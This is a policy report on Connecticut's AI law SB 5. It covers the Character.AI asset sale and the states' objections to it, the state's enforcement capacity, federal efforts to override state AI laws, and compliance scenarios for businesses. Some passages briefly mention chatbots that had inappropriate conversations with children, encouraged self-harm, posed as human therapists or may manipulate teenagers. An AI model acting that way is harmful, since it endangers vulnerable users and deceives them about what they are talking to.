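In November Tong first opposed a separate plan to license some of the company's assets to Disney. He then joined the attorneys general of 40 other states and the District of Columbia in asking the court to reject the main sale. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) lists the full coalition. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan* gives their main objections. The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and it could sell the data again. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company chose it, and the contract did not name its investors.

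The states also argued that the service itself already appeared to break their consumer protection laws, and that further violations would follow from January 1, 2027, under new chatbot laws in Connecticut, California, Colorado and New York.

That last point assumes the service will not change before January. In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, which should prevent many breaches of section 6, at least for users who gave their real age. But section 5 also protects adults, and a "therapist" or "physician" character that claimed to be human would be a problem under it. The argument is therefore a reasonable warning to the buyer but a weaker reason to stop the sale, because a buyer could fix these faults.

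The company has moved towards the states' position on children's data, possibly because of their objection. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, it said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million.

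The concession does not cover teenagers who registered as adults, and adults' chats will still move to the new owner. The company denies that it is selling data to a "data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their accounts. The distinction is fair, but it does not address the objection that the owner might later use or sell the chats for something else, which only binding conditions would prevent.

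The court had not ruled on either sale by early December. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sales around December 31. On that timetable, the new owner would take over one day before Connecticut's companion rules began.

### No lawsuit against OpenAI, and no known case under the act

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Connecticut did not join them. Florida had sued in June. These states relied on their general consumer protection laws, so Tong could bring a similar case under CUTPA without waiting for January. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders.

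Tong also appears not to have announced a case under SB 5 by early December, which is unsurprising because most of the act's duties on businesses had not started and the others were two months old. He may be investigating without saying so. CUTPA generally allows the state to keep the records of an investigation private for up to 18 months, and a company's answers to formal demands can stay private until the investigation ends. If someone complained about a chatbot on January 4, 2027, the public might not see the records until July 2028.

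### Whether the office has enough people

The office's Privacy Section had nine named members in February 2026, including six lawyers, one investigator and a paralegal. They already handled data breaches and the state's general privacy law, which took effect in July 2023. The section resolved its first enforcement action under that law in 2025. If SB 5 follows the same pattern, the first completed case about AI companions might not come until 2029.

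Enforcement of this act may start faster because the section has already investigated chatbots and some breaches are easy to prove. For example, anyone can check whether an operator has posted its crisis protocol online. It takes far more time and technical skill to test whether a companion chatbot manipulates teenagers, or whether a hospital's software changed the outcome of a hiring decision.

To help with those skills, Section 35 of the act requires the Attorney General to work with a non-profit organisation and appoint a technology fellow, who will help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy and advise on legislation and enforcement materials. But the office must do this "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees no new money, and it sets no deadline for the appointment. One fellow could help the lawyers ask better questions but could not test dozens of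 products. For a large case, the office would probably need to hire outside experts.

Lawyers from other parts of the office could help too, though they are busy. In the two weeks to August 6, 2026, Tong's announcements included work on tariffs, hemp, robocalls and gas pipelines, and a $400 million settlement over drug prices (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *2026 Press Releases*, 2026). He did much of this with other states, and the drug settlement involved 43 states and territories.

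The same approach would suit AI companions. Only Connecticut can enforce SB 5, but California, Colorado and New York will also have chatbot laws. The four states could share the cost of testing a product, then each sue under its own law. Joint work is less useful for rules that few other states have, such as the notice that AI companies must give subscribers. For those, companies will mostly deal with a small team in Hartford with many other duties.

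## Federal attempts to restrain state AI laws

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and look for ways to withhold money from states that have them. A year later, the federal government does not appear to have sued Connecticut or denied it money over SB 5, and Congress has not overridden the act, so Connecticut businesses still have to comply. The nearest precedent is in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI and the state agreed to suspend enforcement of its AI law.

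### What can override a state law

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because such an order is only an instruction to federal officials, as Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains. A state law loses its force against the state's wishes only if:

- Congress passes a law that overrides it;
- a federal agency makes a valid rule that conflicts with it, using powers that Congress gave the agency;
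- a court rules that it violates the Constitution.

A state can also voluntarily repeal its law or agree not to enforce it. Colorado has done both, and the funding conditions in Trump's order are meant to persuade other states to do the same.

### The order and its results

The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The table lists the order's main instructions, from the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and any known results of each.

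| Instruction | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | The department joined xAI's Colorado case in April and backed xAI in Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear whether the list has appeared |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | About $20 billion still on hold for states in June |
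| All agencies: consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No known effect on Connecticut |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers: propose a law to Congress | None | A policy framework, released by June |

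Lamont signed SB 5 more than five months after the order, so the order could not have named it. A Commerce list published on time would also have left out SB 5, because the list was to cover existing laws.

The Justice Department had already been a party to the Colorado case for seven weeks when an Associated Press report in June found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The report may still have been right about the money. In November, the department created another AI task force. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026), so it does not seem to be aimed at state laws.

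### The threat to federal money

Bullock thinks the funding conditions have more potential to affect state laws than the rest of the order. The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment" funds, which states planned to spend on things other than building networks. These funds were on hold in June, when the official in charge promised new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The hold affects states generally, so it is not a penalty for SB 5.

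A dispute over California's internet regulations shows how such a condition can work. In October, Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant. If he took the money, California could not enforce those regulations for 14 years.

The order suggests a similar condition for other grants, under which a state with an unwelcome AI law would sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Connecticut's act is unusually vulnerable to this because only the Attorney General can enforce most of its duties on businesses. If the state agreed not to enforce them, a company could, for example, ignore the crisis protocol for AI companions, and probably nobody else could sue under the act. But Connecticut is a wealthy state with a Democratic governor,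 and Bullock expects such states to be more willing than poorer, conservative ones to keep their laws and lose some money.

### The FTC's argument about truthful outputs

In its July proposal, the FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers if it markets its AI as accurate but adjusts the results, without telling them, to satisfy a state's ban on algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that under this argument, federal law would override the state's requirement because a state cannot force a company to break a federal law against deception.

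The argument is weakest at the word "quietly", because a company that told its customers about the adjustment could presumably obey both laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objects that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule, so even a final version would not bind courts as a regulation can.

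This argument is weak against most of Connecticut's act. The rules that bar chatbots from claiming to be human and require image generators to mark their pictures make AI output more truthful.

### What the child-safety exception covers

The order has exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing over Connecticut's rules for minors or an agency from withholding a grant. Law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) is therefore too broad in describing child safety as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts".

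The White House has said separately that it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, the Associated Press reported. That suggests sections 6 and 39 are less likely to be targeted, but officials can interpret this political promise narrowly. In August the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), even though many people would call that ban consumer protection.

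### How Colorado came to suspend its law

xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims under four parts of the Constitution: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado's effort to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department said companies would feel pressure to adjust their systems until differences between groups disappeared. The complaint cites Trump's order, according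 to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

Three days later the court suspended enforcement, at the request of the parties and without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The suspension is very broad:

- Weiser may not even open an investigation.
- It is not limited to xAI, so it also protects Colorado employers, landlords and lenders.
- It covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the narrower one that Governor Jared Polis signed in May.

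xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, a court order blocking the law. The suspension covers violations up to 14 days after the court decides that request. Colorado held a hearing on its draft rules on October 26, according to the schedule in Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, and xAI had not filed its request by mid-November.

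If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12, 2027 to file, almost two weeks after the new law took effect. Weiser could not enforce the law against an employer that rejected an applicant on January 5 without the required notice. Read literally, the order protects that employer permanently, because the protection depends on when the violation happened, not on when the state acts.

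Opponents of Connecticut's act might not get the same result. Colorado was already rewriting its law, so it gave up less by waiting. Connecticut has no replacement planned, so Tong would have little reason to agree to a pause.

### Which of xAI's arguments would work against Connecticut

The equal protection argument fits Connecticut's act badly. The act does not require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it has no exemption for discrimination that increases diversity. The closest it comes is a provision that lets a court consider an employer's bias testing and its response to the results. The Justice Department could argue that this encourages employers to adjust scores by race or sex. But testing is optional, and an employer can respond to a bad result in other ways, such as removing a criterion unrelated to the job.

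Federal civil rights law gives the Justice Department an automatic right to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important, so it could join the Colorado case. If a company challenged Connecticut's chatbot rules purely on free speech grounds, the department would need another way to take part, such as filing a supporting brief.

The interstate commerce argument is also weak. Bullock cites *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision under which a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses. SB 5 treats chatbot companies the same whether or not they are based in Connecticut. An older test lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but Bullock doubts that judges would overrule a legislature's view of those benefits.

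Due process could be a bigger problem for the law, because it requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. A company could reasonably ask how much praise of a 15-year-old is "excessive", or which "industry standards" it has to meet. Courts rarely strike down a whole law over a few vague terms, but they might block the provisions that contain them.

Free speech challenges are the most serious threat, especially to the limits on what chatbots may write to minors and the rules on social media feeds and warning labels.

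A company that wants to block the companion rules before January 1, 2027 may already have waited too long. In Minnesota, xAI sued to block a ban on fake nude images five days before it took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused on September 4, mainly because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. By early December, companies had known about Connecticut's companion rules for six months. The Minnesota decision does not bind Connecticut's courts, but Tong would certainly cite it.

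### Where Congress stands

Congress has the clearest power to override state AI laws but has not used it so far. In 2025, lawmakers removed a temporary ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, and supporters then considered adding one to a military funding bill.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed a narrower measure. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The Associated Press reported that key members of both parties criticised it harshly.

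Under that draft, Connecticut's protections for employees of frontier developers would be the part of SB 5 most at risk, because they apply only to companies that train very large models. The state could reply that these are employment rules and don't limit which models a company can train. The marking rule could also be at risk because it binds the makers of image generators, though it covers what their systems produce rather than how they train them. The rules on hiring software, layoffs and feeds would probably survive.

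The main frontier AI bills under discussion in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If any of them passed, Connecticut's whistleblower rules could remain in force alongside much stricter federal rules.

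Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a different bill in Congress. After Politico published the bill on October 16, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that it would override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the bill's effect on Connecticut is impossible to judge yet.

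### One national rule or many state ones

Trump's order argues that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The administration also fears that state rules could make the United States lose its lead over China.

The point about start-ups is the strongest. A large company can pay lawyers to track every state's laws, but a five-person company that makes a companion app has to learn the notice rules in Connecticut, New York, California and several other states. A single notice can often satisfy them all, such as an hourly message that says the companion is an AI and suggests a break. But the company still has to find out whether this is enough, and check again whenever a state changes its law.

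Tong replies that Congress has offered no rules to replace those it would remove. In November 2025, he and 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws, which he called "a handout to Big Tech" (Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025)). They cited chatbots that had inappropriate conversations with children or encouraged self-harm, and asked Congress to work with them on federal protections instead.

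In September 2026, a coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison's office said that the federal law must let state attorneys general enforce it and must not override state regulation (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

The attorneys general are right that a ban without a replacement would leave children and consumers with less protection. But a federal minimum that every state may exceed would not solve the start-up's problem, because all the state rules would remain. Congress could reasonably compromise by overriding state laws only where it sets detailed rules of its own, such as on how to mark AI-generated images.

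### Which parts of the act are most exposed

The ratings below are rough estimates. The column on Congress assumes a law like the June draft, and the last column covers the equal protection and FTC arguments that opponents have used against Colorado.

| Provision | Congress | Free speech | Arguments used against Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscription notices | Low | Low | Low |
| Frontier developers' employees | High | Low | Low |
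| AI companions, all users | Low | Medium | Low |
| AI companions, minors | Low | High | Low |
| Notices about employment software | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Discrimination using employment software | Low | Low | Medium |
| Marking AI-generated content | Medium | Low to medium | Low |
| AI disclosure with layoff notices | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Social media feeds for minors | Low | High | Low |
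| State agencies' own use of AI | Low | Low | Low |

The rules for minors have the most political protection, since even the White House says it will leave child-safety laws alone, but they are also the most likely to be blocked in court. NetChoice and the companies it represents can sue without help from the federal government.

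## Which businesses are covered and how they can prepare

Kilpatrick describes the act as multiple compliance regimes, and each has its own threshold for which businesses it covers. A start-up with 12 staff can therefore have more duties than a bank with 5,000, and one company can fall under several regimes at once.

| Role | Minimum size | Link to Connecticut | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer that uses automated employment tools | None | Does business and uses the tool in the state | October 2026 (no defence); October 2027 (notices) |
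| Employer that files a WARN notice | 100 full-time workers, under federal law | Files with the state's Labor Department | October 2026 |
| Maker of employment tools | None | Does business in the state | October 2027 |
| Seller of AI subscriptions (HB 5222) | Makes a generative system with more than 1 million monthly users | Sells to consumers in the state | October 2026 |
| Operator of an AI companion | None | Has a user in the state | January 2027 |
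| Generative AI provider | More than 1 million monthly users | State residents can use the system | October 2026 |
| Frontier developer | Trains with more than 10^26 operations; the reporting channel also requires revenue above $500 million | Does business in the state | October 2026; January 2027 (reporting channel) |
| Social media platform | None | Has users in the state | January 2028 |

The rules on employment tools, AI companions and social media feeds apply to businesses of any size. In testimony on an earlier draft of the bill, the business lobby CBIA asked lawmakers to exempt small businesses, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026).

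### Firms based outside Connecticut

Lawmakers used the phrase "doing business in the state" for employers, makers of employment tools and frontier developers, but did not define it. An office, staff or regular sales in Connecticut would almost certainly be enough. The answer is less clear for a California vendor that licenses its software to a single Connecticut factory. A court would probably treat that as doing business in the state, because otherwise the factory could not get the information it needs for its own notices.

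The companion rules protect anyone who uses a companion for personal purposes "within the state", including visitors but not Connecticut residents who are travelling elsewhere. The marking rule refers to Connecticut residents instead. Few companies will want to track users' location or residency, and it is easier to treat all US users the same way.

The law is less clear about hiring across state lines. The notice goes to an "applicant for employment in the state", but the definition of a substantial factor refers to a decision about "an individual in the state". Someone who lives in Springfield, Massachusetts and applies for a job in Hartford might meet only the first description, while a Hartford resident who applies for a job in Boston might meet only the second. An employer can avoid the problem by sending the notice to everyone who applies for a Connecticut job and everyone who applies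 from a Connecticut address.

### A 40-person manufacturer with applicant-ranking software

Suppose a metal parts maker in Waterbury fills eight jobs a year, gets about 30 applications for each, and uses purchased software to rank the applicants.

On October 1, 2026, the business had nothing to file, publish or send. But it could no longer blame the software if a rejected applicant complained of discrimination, so it already had a good reason to find out how the software ranks applicants.

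From October 1, 2027, the employer must give each of its roughly 240 applicants a year a written notice before it makes a decision. A standard notice on the application form can cover every vacancy. The vendor must supply the information for the notice.

The layoff rule does not apply to the manufacturer, even if it closes, because it has fewer than 100 workers. The manufacturer also has no obligations for the chatbot that drafts its emails or the camera system that checks parts for cracks. A chatbot on its website is exempt too, if the firm uses it only for customer service and does not market it as a companion.

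### An out-of-state start-up with a companion app

A company in Austin, Texas, has 12 staff and 40,000 users. About 500 of those users are in Connecticut, and 100 of them pay $10 a month.

The start-up had no obligations under the act on October 1, 2026. The subscription and marking rules apply only above a million monthly users, so it did not have to get written acceptance from its 100 subscribers or include provenance data in the portraits its companions generate. Connecticut's older law on automatic renewals still applies to its subscriptions.

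On January 1, 2027, the start-up must meet all the companion rules at once, just as a company with 50 million users must. Blocking users in Connecticut, where it earns only $12,000 a year, would save little because California, New York and several other states have similar rules.

If the app passes a million users, its maker should check whether the marking and subscription rules now apply. The app could also become a covered platform in January 2028 if it starts recommending characters or stories that users have posted.

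### A national employer planning layoffs

An insurer has 12,000 employees, 600 of them in Hartford. It plans to cut 250 of the Hartford jobs on March 15, 2027, and another 120 on December 15.

The insurer did not have to disclose anything on October 1, 2026, because the requirement applies only when it files a WARN notice. It must file its first notice by January 14, 2027, and answer the AI question then. If it also cuts 400 jobs in Ohio, it does not have to explain those cuts to Connecticut.

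The notice for the December layoffs is due by October 16, 2027. If the insurer uses software to rank the 350 remaining staff in September, the new notice duty probably won't apply. If it does so in early October, it must first notify all 350 people and describe the nature of the decision, so staff would learn that dismissals were likely before the company had chosen anyone.

The insurer could instead send a general notice months earlier that it may use software in decisions on promotion and dismissal. This might be enough, because the act sets no maximum time between notice and decision, but a notice that doesn't mention the layoffs describes the decision less clearly.

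The act has no rules for the AI that insurers use to price policies or assess claims. Insurance, discrimination and privacy laws may still apply to those systems.

### An order of work

Most published advice to employers begins with making a list of the software they use. The act does not require private firms to keep such a list, but it is hard to comply without knowing which tools influence which decisions.

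| Step | Does the act require it? | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the AI in use | No, lawyers' advice | Now |
| 2. Decide which roles the firm has and who is responsible | No, lawyers' advice | Now |
| 3. Meet the duties already in force | Yes | Now |
| 4. Amend vendor contracts | No, unless the vendor is to take over the employer's notices | At the next renewal, and before October 2027 |
| 5. Test employment tools for bias | No, but a court may consider the results | Now, because the no-defence rule has begun |
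| 6. Draft notices | Yes, if the firm's products or tools require them | By January 1, 2027 for AI companions; by October 1, 2027 for employment tools |

The list should cover more than hiring. *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, recommends including everything from finding candidates to disciplining employees. *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*, which the CHRO Association wrote for heads of human resources, adds pay, departures and vendor tools their departments may have overlooked. The manufacturer could probably finish its list in an afternoon, but the insurer may find that different offices bought different products.

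A firm that uses an employment tool can become a developer, since the term covers anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" such a tool. If the insurer retrained a vendor's software on its own past hires and passed the new version to a subsidiary, it would have to give the subsidiary the information it needs for its notices.

Employers should arrange vendor contracts before preparing employment notices because they depend on the vendor for much of the content. A two-year contract signed in December 2026 will still be running when the notice duty begins, so it should set a deadline for the vendor to explain how the tool assesses people and require the vendor to update that explanation when the tool changes. The CHRO Association also suggests audit rights and indemnification, under which the vendor covers some of the employer's losses. Indemnification alone does not make the vendor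 responsible for sending the notices.

The manufacturer will struggle to test for bias with only 240 applicants a year. As an alternative, Proskauer mentions using products that the developer has already tested. The manufacturer should ask for test results on the current version and keep its own scores to look for patterns across several years.

Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* recommends drafting the employment notices and procedures for human review by the end of 2026. Drafting early does no harm, but the notices are not due until October 2027 and the act does not require human review, so an employer short of time should test first.

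Firms should work from the text of the law, because even lawyers' summaries contain mistakes:

- Marmor and colleagues tell employers to explain rejections and let applicants correct their data, duties that lawmakers removed in April.
- Kilpatrick's list of what the employment notice must contain leaves out how the tool will assess personal data, which may be the hardest part to write.
- Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies to look for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that does not exist in the employment rules.
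- CBIA tells members that lawmakers excluded private lawsuits over the whistleblower rules, but section 2 contains no such exclusion.

No public survey appears to measure how ready Connecticut firms are, but legislative testimony suggests that some of the relevant software is already common. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, told lawmakers that many of its members use automated tools to screen applicants and schedule shifts.

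### What businesses object to

CBIA objects mainly to duplication, cost and legal risk. Its *AI, Data Privacy Bills Advance Despite Growing Concerns* (2026) warned of "duplicative and burdensome" rules for small businesses that lack the resources to deal with them. Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican, made a similar argument for small and emerging technology firms, according to Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Sen. Hwang Warns AI Bill Could Undermine CT's Innovation Economy* (2026). He supported the training academy and the safeguards for children, but said that combining everything in one bill made it hard to separate good policies from costly ones.

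The argument that the act duplicates existing law is fair for the no-defence rule, since employers were already responsible for discrimination. It is weaker for the notices, because older employment law did not generally require employers to tell applicants that software had ranked them.

The cost argument is strongest for small firms. If checking the software and writing the notice cost $3,000 in staff and legal time, the manufacturer would pay $375 for each of its eight hires in the first year, while an employer that hires 3,000 people would pay $1 each. The state has published no estimate of private costs, so the $3,000 is only an illustration. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) covers only public money and puts the state's own costs at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million in the first year, including the cost of seven new employees for the Attorney General.

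An earlier bill would have required businesses to conduct impact assessments, run risk management programmes and keep records. Hartford Business Journal quoted CBIA's Chris Davis objecting to these requirements, none of which the 2026 act imposes on private employers.

After the act passed, Davis said it could "unintentionally penalize employers for using common, lawful tools". The no-defence rule creates no liability for an employer that has not discriminated, but the notices could lead to more complaints, including unfounded ones, because more rejected applicants will know that software was involved.

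Technology groups opposed the March draft more broadly. NetChoice called some of its standards unconstitutionally vague and wanted lawmakers to pass only the workforce programmes. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for a pause. Chamber of Progress argued that the rules for minors would encourage companies to collect data to verify ages, and that it was too early to require watermarks. The privacy concern is reasonable, particularly for the social media rules. The watermark argument looks weaker, since most files in the September test of popular AI tools already carried machine-readable signals.

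### How supporters replied, and who got what

The bill's sponsors compared the employment rules to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people know and dispute the information behind a credit decision. The comparison fits the March draft better than the final act, under which applicants can learn about the tool but can't dispute its data. Representative Nick Menapace responded to the complaint that Connecticut was acting alone by citing similar work in New York and Vermont.

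Some small firms supported the bill. Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps businesses adopt AI, praised its "smart, focused approach" to employment decisions. He also liked a provision that would have made bias testing a defence against discrimination claims. Lawmakers later weakened that provision.

Unions and Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, thought the draft was too weak. They saw a loophole in the exception for automated tools that would be obvious to a "reasonable person", but the final law kept the exception. The table compares some of their other requests with the final employment rules.

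| Request | Who made it | In the final act? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small businesses | CBIA | No |
| Cover only decisions that no person oversees | NECTA, a telecommunications trade group | No |
| Add a cure period | NECTA | Yes, at the Attorney General's discretion, for breaches before 2028 |
| Drop explanations after a decision | American Staffing Association | Yes |
| Require impact assessments | Connecticut AFL-CIO, a union federation | No |
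| Require human review of every AI decision | Connecticut AFL-CIO | No |
| Let workers sue over breaches | Several unions and Connecticut Voices for Children | No |

Businesses did better than unions on the employment rules. CBIA takes credit for a narrower definition of the tools, protection for trade secrets and enforcement by the Attorney General instead of private lawsuits. The staffing association asked lawmakers to accept pop-ups as notice. The final act requires written notice but prescribes no format, so a clear pop-up on the application page may be enough.
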